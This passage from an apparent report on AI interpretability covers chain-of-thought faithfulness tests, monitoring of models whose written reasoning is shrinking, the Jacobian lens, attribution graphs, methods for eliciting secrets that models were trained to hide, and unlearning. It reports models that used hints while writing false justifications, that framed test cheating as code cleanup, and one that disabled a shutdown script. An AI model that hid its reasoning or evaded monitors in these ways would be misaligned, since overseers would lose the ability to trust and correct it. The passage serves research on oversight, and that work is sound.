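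Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, so they may be unlike the patterns that models produce by themselves. The experiments don't show how often ordinary features combine so strangely, but they do show that a network can treat a sum quite differently from its parts. An inspector therefore has to check combinations instead of assuming that their effects follow from the labels, and 286,000 active neurons form about 41 billion pairs.

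Studying neurons also leaves out attention, because all the neurons are in the MLPs. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects researchers to use separate tools for the MLPs, the residual stream and attention. For the residual stream, he favours methods that treat a concept as a group of dimensions. In image models, for instance, the concept of a rabbit occupies a few dimensions, with the ears in one part of that space and the face in another.

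The choice of text could also make the results look better than they are. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether Goodfire's descriptions would hold up on jailbreaks, nonsense, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. The proposed test is whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does. An inspector learns very little when a neuron labelled "Colorado" fires on a page about Colorado, but the label becomes useful if it helps explain something the page doesn't make obvious.

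### Networks trained to be readable

Developers could train a network whose parts are easy to follow, instead of looking for good parts in a finished one. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI took this approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the work behind the small circuits in Gao's ambitious programme. In an ordinary transformer, nearly every neuron connects to every channel of the residual stream. Gao's team removed most of these connections by keeping the largest weights in each part of the network after each training step and setting the others to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained.

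Limiting each neuron to a few connections encourages the network to keep its computations separate, because a neuron can't draw a little information from everywhere or easily spread its output across the whole stream. The researchers also limited how many activations could be nonzero, though less severely. To find the circuit for a task, they removed as many parts as possible while keeping the model's performance at a set level.

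One task was to close a quoted string in the programming language Python, where the closing quotation mark must match the opening one, whether single or double. The team could follow the model's whole method. Early in the network, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. Much later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text. The model then produces the matching mark.

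Another circuit estimated how deeply nested the brackets in a text were by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding tokens. The researchers realised that a long list would dilute this average. Two open brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but among 200 tokens they give only 0.01. They used this to construct inputs that made the model choose the wrong closing bracket. This explanation did predict something that a reader of the prompt would probably have missed.

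Across a set of simple programming tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary models with a similar error score. But the sparse models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. This is partly because AI chips are designed to multiply full grids of numbers and save little time when most of the entries are zero.

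Larger sparse models offered a better tradeoff between ability and readability, but the team hadn't managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits simple. The most capable models have many thousands of times more nonzero weights. A developer would be unlikely to build a leading model this way if it cost even 100 times as much for the same performance.

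Researchers have also tried making other parts of a network sparse. Barez and colleagues list several approaches to building readable networks, including sparse features, sparse attention and replacing the network's basic operations with different ones. In work from December 2025, Draye and colleagues further trained finished models to use fewer attention connections. In models with a billion parameters, they removed more than 99% of these connections with almost no loss of performance, and the circuits they found afterwards were much simpler. This method takes far less compute than training a sparse model from the beginning, but it leaves the MLPs as they were.

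Cammarata's image model is a more hopeful precedent, because engineers had adopted the changes to improve learning, and the model became readable as a side effect, with no loss of capability. If that holds for language models too, developers may not have to choose between a capable network and a readable one. But his evidence is much stronger for image recognition, where he could train the network with and without the changes and compare the results.

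Gao's team has suggested avoiding this drawback in another way, by training a sparse model as a readable stand-in for an ordinary one. They add "bridges" that translate activations between the two models at each layer, so researchers can find a feature in the sparse model and edit the matching pattern in the original. In early experiments, some of these edits had the expected effect. An inspector who relied on the stand-in would still need to show that the original model reaches its answers in the same way, including on inputs that were not in either model's training data.

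## Whether unspoken reasoning can be followed

An inspector can sometimes follow a model's reasoning without understanding its neurons, because many models write a chain of thought before they answer. DeepMind's team needed little more than that text to work out why Gemini 2.5 Pro had disabled a shutdown script. This works only if the model writes down the steps that matter and those steps are the ones that led to its answer.

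### What models leave out of their chains of thought

In April 2025, Anthropic published a test of this on two models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, which was made in China. The researchers asked each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. Some hints were harmless, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. Others were more troubling, such as a message that said the model had gained unauthorised access to a system, gave the answer, and left the model to decide whether to use it. Some hints were deliberately wrong. After confirming that a model had used a hint, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint.

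Claude mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and R1 only 39%. For the group of hints that included the message about unauthorised access, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were on average much longer than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving it out to save space.

The team suspected that training on harder problems would make a model rely more on its written reasoning, and so mention hints more often. When they trained an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult maths and coding problems, the rate rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, the team rewarded the model during training for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. It learned to do so more than 99% of the time, yet in most test settings it mentioned the hint in under 2% of cases.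 It often wrote a false justification instead. In one example, a hint pointed to fish as the answer to a question about what raises the risk of cancer, and the model argued at length for fish in its chain of thought without mentioning the hint.

These questions were easy enough that the models could use a hint without writing anything down. Copying an answer from a note takes one step, while a long plan takes many, and Anthropic accepts that a model may have to write down its real reasoning on harder tasks. The experiments are good evidence that a chain of thought is not a complete record, but weaker evidence that it would fail to expose a complicated scheme.

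The exact percentages are also less reliable than they look. Researchers have since repeated the hint tests on thirty models, and they couldn't reproduce the original results for R1. This may be partly because another language model judges whether each chain of thought relied on the hint, and a newer judge rated R1's text as far more faithful than an older one did. All thirty models still followed wrong hints some of the time, and they were more likely to acknowledge a hint when it was wrong than when it was right.

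### Models that write less

By September 2026 there was a more basic problem, which was that the newest models had begun to write less. The tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In each test, one model does a task while a second model, the monitor, reads its chain of thought and answers a question about what it did. The question might be whether a hint changed its answer, or whether it cheated on a coding problem. The score combines the share of real cases that the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases that it correctly clears:

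$$\text{score} = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}.$$

A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases. One that catches 90% of real cases and clears 80% of innocent ones scores 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8).

Monitors that read only the chain of thought scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of text. OpenAI traces most of the gap to Astra's shorter chains of thought, which often leave out or weaken the evidence a monitor needs and are sometimes empty. When both models wrote at length, most of the gap closed. The monitor was a version of Sol, so it might have followed Sol's style more easily than Astra's, although OpenAI doesn't offer this explanation.

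Length explained only part of the difference. In tests on destructive actions and on health questions that included a patient's opinion, Astra remained harder to monitor than Sol even when it wrote as much. The testers added information that shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason. On some impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a way of cheating as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol more openly called it a way around the rules. OpenAI says this isn't necessarily deliberate obfuscation. Monitors given only the models' actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol, partly because Astra more often acknowledged in its final answers what had influenced them.

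The UK's AI Security Institute measured how much Astra can do without writing any reasoning. It gave the model competition maths problems, graded by how long they take people to solve, and looked for the length at which the model succeeded half the time. Astra reached 30.9 minutes, more than eight times the 3.6 minutes reached by Sol, an older model. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. It also found that Astra's written reasoning was more compressed than Sol's and had more phrases whose meaning was unclear.

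Anthropic's newer models show a similar trend. If the institute's estimate is even roughly right, a model can now work through a problem that takes people half an hour without writing down any reasoning for an inspector to read. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

### Recurrent depth

A model's design limits how much it can work out without writing. An ordinary transformer runs each of its layers once per token. Attention can bring in activations from earlier tokens, but each layer can use only what the layers below it have produced, so a network with 80 layers can't carry out a chain of more than 80 dependent steps in one pass. To go further, it has to write tokens, which go back into the first layer as input it can build on.

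Writing is a narrow channel. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most

$$\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 17$$

bits of information, while the residual stream holds thousands of numbers for each token. The narrowness is useful to an inspector, because a long chain of reasoning has to pass repeatedly through a form that people can read.

Recurrent depth loosens this limit. A model with this design, also called a looped transformer, runs one block of layers several times before it produces the next token. If $F$ is the block and $h^{(r)}$ is the residual stream after $r$ passes, then

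$$h^{(r)} = F\big(h^{(r-1)}\big), \qquad r = 1, \dots, R.$$

Suppose the network has 20 layers before the block, 40 in it and 20 after it. With one pass through the block it takes 80 steps, and with three passes it takes 160. The extra 80 steps produce no text, and their results stay in the activations.

In early September 2026, The Information reported that Astra makes limited use of recurrent depth. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), a repost of a TechCrunch article, includes reactions from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI. Its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, feared that developers would increase the number of passes until a model reasoned "entirely or almost entirely in latent space". Its chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, didn't know whether Astra was much harder to monitor, but he thought that pushing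 the technique further could make reading a chain of thought useless.

OpenAI disputes The Information's report, according to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026). It accepts that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but says it didn't intend this. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that the depth of computation in its current models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". That would allow a modest loop, like the one in the example, but not hundreds of passes.

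A looped model can also still write out its reasoning. As the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka points out, the loop adds hidden computation before each token, just as ordinary layers do. A model that makes more passes may need fewer written steps, but so may a larger one.

Pachocki blames the decline on causes other than the model's architecture and told reporters he expects monitoring to keep getting harder. If he is right, developers can't solve the problem by avoiding loops, because more capable models of any design would tend to write down a smaller share of their reasoning. Inspectors would have to find the missing steps in the activations.

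### How the Jacobian lens works

Anthropic's Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is an attempt to follow a model's unspoken reasoning. It turns the activations at any layer into a list of words the model is disposed to say, either next or later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the method in full.

A Jacobian is a table in which each entry records how much one output changes relative to a small change in one input. If raising the third number in a middle layer by 0.01 raises the first number in the last layer by 0.02, the entry for that pair is 2. The whole table predicts how any small enough change to the middle layer will alter the last layer.

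A Jacobian from a single prompt isn't a good guide to what a pattern represents, because it also reflects what the model is doing with the pattern at that moment. A pattern for spiders might make "eight" more likely in a question about legs and "silk" more likely in a question about webs. To find what the pattern does in general, the researchers average over many contexts:

$$J_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\sum_{s \le u}\frac{\partial h^{(p)}_{L,u}}{\partial h^{(p)}_{\ell,s}}.$$

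Here $h^{(p)}_{\ell,s}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $s$ of prompt $p$, and $h^{(p)}_{L,u}$ is the stream after the last layer, $L$, at the same token or a later one. The sum runs over pairs of tokens in 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's training text, and $N$ is the number of pairs. Averaging should mostly remove particular uses of the pattern, such as "eight" and "silk", and leave the word "spider", which the pattern makes more likely across many subjects. The average includes later tokens because a model may use a concept well before naming it.

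To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by this average and then apply the model's own final step:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The function "norm" rescales the vector, the matrix $W_U$ gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and "softmax" converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Sorting the tokens by these numbers produces the list of words. In effect, one matrix replaces all the layers that the activation hasn't yet passed through. Each layer's matrix has to be computed only once, so it is practical to run the lens on a lot of text.

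An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$ and applies the final step directly. This assumes the middle of the network represents words the same way as the end. The two methods agree closely in the last few layers, but the J-lens produces sensible words in earlier layers where the logit lens does not.

Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction $v_i$ in the residual stream, given by a row of $W_U J_\ell$. There are more tokens than dimensions, so someone who used enough of these directions could build almost any activation from them. Anthropic therefore defines the J-space as the set of activations that only a few can build:

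$$h_J = \sum_{i \in S} a_i v_i, \qquad a_i \ge 0, \qquad |S| \le k.$$

The researchers usually set $k$ to no more than 25, because they found roughly that many directions meaningfully active at once. The J-space part of a real activation is the nearest point of this kind, and the rest lies outside the J-space.

### Replacing a spider with an ant

The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it answered "8". It presumably had to identify the animal first, although the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens showed "spider" in the model's middle layers.

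That alone doesn't prove that the model used the concept, so the team replaced it. They split the activation into an amount of the spider direction, an amount of the ant direction and a remainder $r$, and then exchanged the two amounts:

$$h = c_{\text{spider}}\,v_{\text{spider}} + c_{\text{ant}}\,v_{\text{ant}} + r \quad\longrightarrow\quad h' = c_{\text{ant}}\,v_{\text{spider}} + c_{\text{spider}}\,v_{\text{ant}} + r.$$

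The researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activation at every token and left everything else unchanged. For example, 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" became 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". The model's answer then changed from "8" to "6", the number of legs on an ant.

The team tested whether the swap had simply inserted the answer, which could happen if the ant direction also weakly represented the number six. They compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer itself at different depths. The concept swap took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had worked out the answer.

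The method failed fairly often. On 50 prompts that each needed one unstated step, swapping that step put the expected new answer first 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. In another experiment, researchers used the same kind of swap across several questions, for example replacing "France" with "China" as the model answered questions about the capital, language and continent. Only 76 of 192 swaps worked, and 101 worked at double strength. They worked best for countries, which showed up strongly in the lens beforehand, and poorly for number words, which didn't. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in a way that doesn't match the words for them.

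Other examples look more like the working that a person might show on paper. When Opus 4.5 solved

$$(4 + 17) \times 2 + 7 = 49$$

without writing any steps, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. When Sonnet 4.5 had to finish a rhyming couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" before the second line had started. The model ended the line with "the coming fight". After the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", it wrote "morning light", so the planned rhyme had also affected the word before it.

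Models can reason about one thing while writing about another. The team told Sonnet 4.5 to work out $3^2 - 2$ while copying out a sentence about an old painting. The model copied the sentence perfectly. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". Someone reading only the text could not have told that the model was doing arithmetic.

### What survives without the J-space

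The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations, but changing it often changes the model's answer. The researchers built probes for the unstated steps in 90 prompts without using the lens, then split each probe into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part usually accounted for only 10 to 15% of the probe's variation. Swapping it alone changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. The remainder's effect also seems to have come mainly through the J-space, because the 28% fell to 6% when the researchers held the relevant J-space directions fixed.

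One reason may be how the network is connected. *A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that far more components read from and write to J-space patterns than ordinary ones, about a hundred times as many in some parts of the network. The title refers to a theory of the human brain in which information becomes available for speech and deliberate thought once it enters a small shared channel that many specialised systems can read. Anthropic compares the model and the brain by function, and says the results don't show whether Claude feels anything.

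The team also tried removing the J-space by deleting the ten most active word directions at every token, across a range of layers. They left alone any word the model was already likely to say next, because they wanted to disrupt its reasoning and not just its ability to name the answer. In the strongest version of the test, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

The model still wrote fluently, and it answered multiple-choice questions, recognised whether a text was positive or negative, and picked out answers from a passage about as well as before. Its translations, summaries and sonnets were much worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Its performance on open-ended trivia questions also suffered badly, which shows that the affected tasks weren't simply those that require reasoning rather than remembering.

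On school maths problems, deleting the J-space did much less harm when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer immediately. Anthropic attributes this to the model writing down what it would otherwise have to hold in its activations. This fits the recent decline in monitoring, since a model that can hold more steps internally has less need to write them down. It also suggests that some of the reasoning that has disappeared from the text may still be readable with the lens.

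### What the lens misses

Most of a model's computation lies outside the J-space, and some of it uses information that an inspector would want to see. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish while researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for the language, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. It must have had another representation of the language that the swap didn't change.

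In that case the lens at least showed the word "Spanish". A similar experiment used text with lines of a fixed width. To continue such text, a model has to track how many characters it has written to start new lines in the right place. Sonnet 4.5 did this well, but no numbers appeared in the lens, and changing counts in the forties to counts in the sixties did not change where it broke the line. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and the model answered "46". The same edit then changed its answer to "65".

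An inspector who doesn't find a piece of information with the lens can't conclude that the model isn't using it. Anthropic suggests that, roughly, information enters the J-space when the model has to report it or use it in an unfamiliar way, and stays outside when the task is routine. But Anthropic can't yet predict which tasks will be routine for a model, and it warns that bad behaviour might also become so well practised that it bypasses the J-space. The lens has revealed signs of hidden aims and of models recognising that they were being tested, but Anthropic doesn't think monitoring the J-space is enough by itself.

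The lens also says little about early layers. In roughly the first third of the network its lists are mostly noise, either because the model hasn't yet formed concepts it could put into words or because the lens can't read them at that depth. The researchers looked for evidence that didn't depend on the lens by giving the model a blend of two country names,

$$e = \alpha\,e_A + (1-\alpha)\,e_B,$$

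in sentences such as one about a place that somebody's sister had always wanted to visit. In the early layers, the activations changed gradually as $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1. From a little over a third of the way through, they stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. This is the depth at which the lens starts to produce sensible words, so something does seem to change there. It doesn't rule out earlier content that the lens can't detect.

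The basic method can name only concepts that correspond to a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, appears as two separate words, and a person has to connect them. More abstract ideas may be spread over many words or match none. The researchers have begun to derive directions for longer phrases but expect to improve on their first attempts.

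Even a perfect list of concepts would leave out how they are related. A list containing "dog", "man" and "bite" doesn't show who bit whom. Some lists make no sense, and Anthropic hasn't systematically measured how often that happens. Activation verbalisers can describe relations in full sentences, but they need more compute, and their descriptions may include made-up details.

### A cleaner lens

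Ayonrinde and Lindsey have improved the way the lens takes its average. The original gives every token in the sample text equal weight, and some tokens produce very noisy Jacobians that spoil the result. Their version, the J++ lens, sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster and combines them with learned weights:

$$J^{++}_\ell = \sum_k w_k\,J^{(k)}_\ell.$$

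In practice, the weights mostly remove clusters that give poor readings. The new lens also uses a different method of tracing influence backwards through the network, which other researchers introduced to get better readings from early layers. It also filters out words that appear for no good reason. The new lens is still one matrix per layer, so researchers can use it wherever they used the original.

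Its better results in preliminary tests suggest that it helps with the noise, but a cleaner average won't let the lens identify concepts that have no words or show how concepts fit together. For looped models, researchers would probably also need a separate matrix for every pass, because the same layer does different work on each one.

### Tracing a circuit

Circuit tracing supplies some of the relations that the lens leaves out. It is the method that Lindsey and colleagues used to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku got from "Dallas" to "Austin". Its result is an attribution graph, a diagram of one computation on one prompt. Each point in the graph is an active feature, and each arrow shows how much one feature contributed to another. In simplified form, the contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

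$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is how active the first feature is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection between them on that prompt. A strong arrow from "Texas" to "Austin" means that the Texas feature did a lot to produce the answer.

The J-lens might show "Texas" at the right moment, but it wouldn't show that "Dallas" had led to it, or that the model had also gone straight from "Dallas" to "Austin". A graph shows both. But a graph covers only the prompt it was made for, and researchers first have to train a large dictionary of features and work out what the features mean. The lens uses one set of matrices for every prompt, and its output is already labeled.

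Graphs also leave out much of the computation they describe. Some of it ends up in the error nodes, which nobody can interpret. Researchers prune the weaker connections to make the graph small enough to study, which can discard many small influences that matter in combination.

The method also doesn't explain the model's attention patterns. Researchers hold these patterns fixed when they calculate the contributions, so the graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why the model attended where it did. This matters little in the Dallas example. In a multiple-choice question, though, selecting which option to attend to may be most of the reasoning, and the graph would show only what happened after that selection.

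## Whether stored knowledge and secrets can be found

The Jacobian lens and circuit tracing both analyze activations, so they can detect only what a model is using at the time. Most of a model's stored knowledge is unused at any given moment. For example, a model that can name the capital of every country does not need those facts to correct a spelling mistake, so its activations during that task may contain no sign of them.

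### Why memory is hard to list

As far as researchers can tell, many neurons across several layers each supply part of a fact when the right cue arrives. No part of the weights contains the fact as a written sentence. Suppose a few dozen neurons together supply "Canberra" when the residual stream represents Australia and capital cities. When the model reads a soup recipe, those neurons are nearly inactive and add almost nothing to the stream. Their weights are still in the file, but to find the fact there, an inspector would have to work out which neurons belong together and what activates them.

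The context and an agent's notes are much easier to list than the knowledge in the weights, because they are text. But a note could be written in a secret code whose key is in the weights.

Even the right question doesn't always bring a fact out. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, put about 1,700 questions to three small open models, asking for example who somebody's spouse was or which company made a product. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and trained a probe to judge from the model's activations whether an answer was correct. They then measured knowledge of a fact as

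$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one right and one wrong answer}}.$$

The score can come from the probe or from the probabilities the model gives its own words. By this measure, the probe found on average 40% more knowledge than the best score based on the model's output, though the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, yet the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The researchers had to add that answer to the list themselves, because the probe can only score answers it is given.

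### Models trained to keep a secret

These models weren't hiding anything. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) studied deliberate secrecy by training models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One group gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever writing it. Another gave advice suited to a man or to a woman but claimed not to know the user's gender. A third followed instructions written in Base64, which encodes data as a string of letters and digits, without ever revealing them. The first two secrets were in the weights, and the third was in the context.

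A smaller language model acted as the auditor and had to guess the secret. The team told it what kind of secret to look for, and when the secret was a gender, it had only two options. The team also gave it results from either a method that examines the audited model's internals, such as the logit lens or a sparse autoencoder, or a trick that needs no access to them.

The most successful trick was prefilling, in which the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. In a variation, the model continued the user's side of the conversation. When the auditor asked about the secrets directly, these tricks revealed the user's gender and the encoded instructions more than 90% of the time. The internal methods also helped with both secrets, but less. Nearly every method failed to reveal the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed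 that word in English. Prefilling worked notably better when the researchers asked for the word in another language.

Cywiński and colleagues attribute the weaker results of the internal methods to the fact that a model can refuse to answer without recalling the secret, so on many attempts the activations did not contain it. The internal methods did better on ordinary requests, such as asking for a hint, which required the model to use what it knew.

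In an earlier draft of the paper, the internal methods looked much better at finding the secret word. The team had trained the models in that draft on little except the secret, which biased their activations towards the word even when it was irrelevant. Adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data removed most of the internal methods' advantage. Other experiments with planted secrets could have the same flaw.

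### Secrets that researchers didn't plant

Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misstate politically sensitive facts, which gives researchers a more natural test. For *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues wrote 90 questions on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. They checked the models' answers against more than 1,500 facts taken from an uncensored American model.

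Over ten attempts at each question, one small Qwen model revealed 26% of the facts about censored subjects. After further training on examples of honesty on unrelated subjects, it revealed 73%. The examples couldn't have taught it the missing facts, so it must have known them already. Putting 16 unrelated questions with truthful answers in the prompt also worked well, as did presenting the question as plain text to continue instead of as a chat. Both methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek's R1. Much of the gain seems to come from disrupting the habit of censorship, since even random chat in the prompt made the models more truthful.

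Looking inside the model helped less. The team tried a sparse autoencoder, but most of its features just reflected the words in the text. Probes could tell true answers from false ones fairly well, but showing the model its own answer as if another model had written it, and asking whether it was accurate, was simpler and worked as well or better.

Continuing the user's side of the conversation had worked well on the planted secrets, but it made the answers worse here. Success against one kind of secrecy therefore does not reliably predict success against another. None of the methods removed every falsehood. It is also unclear whether the small model never learned the other 27% of the facts or was still withholding them.

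### Training a model to read activations

Activation verbalisers let researchers ask about a secret without relying on the model that keeps it. In one approach, LatentQA, researchers give a model a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and record its activations during a conversation. They pass the activations to a second model, usually a copy of the first, and ask it something like "What is the assistant's tone?" They wrote the instruction, so they know the right answer and can train the second model to give it.

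Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on a wider range of tasks. Their oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each activation under study. Early in the oracle's network, they add the borrowed activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at that placeholder, scaled to the same length:

$$h'_i = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}.$$

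The oracle then answers in ordinary words. Its training tasks were to answer questions about hidden instructions, answer yes-or-no questions about texts, and predict the words just before or after the point where an activation came from. The last task needs no human labels, so researchers can generate as many examples as they like. The training set had about a million examples, none of them from models with secrets.

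The oracles still did better than earlier internal methods on the secrets that Cywiński and colleagues had planted. They found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method, and the encoded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. On two of the three secrets, they matched or beat the best methods that don't look inside the model. The exception was evidently the encoded instruction, where prefilling had succeeded more than 90% of the time.

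Another of their experiments comes closer to a search of long-term memory. The team trained models on biographies of 100 invented people, each with six attributes, such as a favourite food and a favourite board game. They then gave a model only a sentence with a person's name and asked the oracle about that person's attributes. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained copy, and the oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku was right 35% of the time. The name had evidently triggered recall of some of the biography. But the open models answered more than 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly.

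### Descriptions that nobody has to prompt

An oracle answers the question it gets, so the inspector still has to think of the question. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, remove that requirement. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. The first receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$ of up to a few hundred words. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation, producing $R(z)$. Training rewards both for making the error small:

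$$\lVert h - R(z)\rVert_2^2.$$

The team first trains both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, to keep the descriptions readable. By the end of training, the rebuilt activations account for 60 to 80% of the variation in the originals.

A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a true description. An NLA's description of a passage about Korean history included a historical source that the passage never mentioned. Errors usually follow this pattern, with the right subject but an invented detail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust broad themes more than details, and to give more weight to a claim that recurs across neighbouring tokens. They also deleted individual claims to see whether the reconstruction got worse. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to establish whether any particular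 claim was true.

All of these checks concern claims about the input text, which anyone can read. Nobody has a comparable way to check a claim about what the model was thinking. The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it may infer something plausible instead of reading it from the activation. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a related problem, in which an oracle reconstructs the surrounding text and answers from that, so its answer can seem to reveal the model's thoughts when it mostly reflects the oracle's understanding of the text.

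Verbalisers may also have memories of their own. In an experiment with a planted goal, Anthropic trained a model on documents about a made-up Oxford study. An NLA for that model sometimes named the study, although the NLA's own training text never mentioned it. The NLA had started as a copy of the model, so its weights contained the same memory. It did reveal something the model had learned, but the information may have come from the NLA's own weights rather than from the activation.

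### Whether better training fixes the problem

Anthropic's team found that the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) reports that when the same basic method was used on three other model families, unsupported details increased even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. Chen proposes training the verbaliser on the whole range of activations that would fit a description, which slows this increase.

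In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried a more direct solution. They briefly had another model reward true claims about the text and penalise false ones at the end of training, which improved accuracy substantially. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, presumably because vague claims are harder to get wrong.

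They also tested whether NLAs could reveal things that a model picks up from a text but can't report, such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. Qwen3-8B, a small model, was usually better at naming the language from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, did far better from the essay alone.

With further training, descriptions of old books became less informative about when the books were written, even as the reconstructions improved. Training rewards whatever helps rebuild the activation, and a fact that matters to an inspector may help very little. The choice of activation also matters. For six secret words, an NLA did better with activations from early layers than with those from the layer it had trained on. Descriptions of activations from the start of the model's reply also mentioned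 the secret word far more often than those from anywhere else, so an inspector who sampled the wrong token could easily miss it.

Reading every token would avoid that problem, but each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so a 10,000-token transcript would need about five million tokens for a single layer. Anthropic considers it impractical to cover longer transcripts in full.

Confidence scores can help an inspector judge an oracle's guesses. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) found that on the secret-word task, when an inspector could list the possible words in advance, the best approach was to have the oracle score each one. Without a list, the most reliable sign was how often 20 separate answers agreed. But an oracle that consistently fails on a concept could give 20 answers that agree and are all wrong. *When Activation Oracles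 Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that fail on particular concepts, and distinguishes between a concept being present in an activation and an oracle being able to put it into words.

### What survives unlearning

Developers sometimes use methods called unlearning to delete knowledge from a model, such as how to make a biological weapon. The resulting models are a useful test of whether inspectors can find hidden knowledge, because a model that has supposedly forgotten something may only have stopped revealing it.

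Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start with an exact definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If the true year had been 1949, and a model had learned that and then fully unlearned it, its final weights should give no clue to the difference. If $Y$ is the true answer, $\theta$ the original weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning, removal means that

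$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big) = 0,$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so the researchers tested it indirectly. They took facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century, and divided them into two groups. They made a model unlearn both groups and then retrained it on the first. If the second group had really gone, this shouldn't have brought it back. But the model's accuracy on the second group returned close to its original level. For every method they tried, the recovery rate

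$$\frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning and retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

was at least 88% for facts from the model's main training.

Guessing can inflate that percentage. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, a model that had forgotten everything would still score about 25% by guessing, for a recovery rate of 42%. But 88% is far more than guessing alone would explain.

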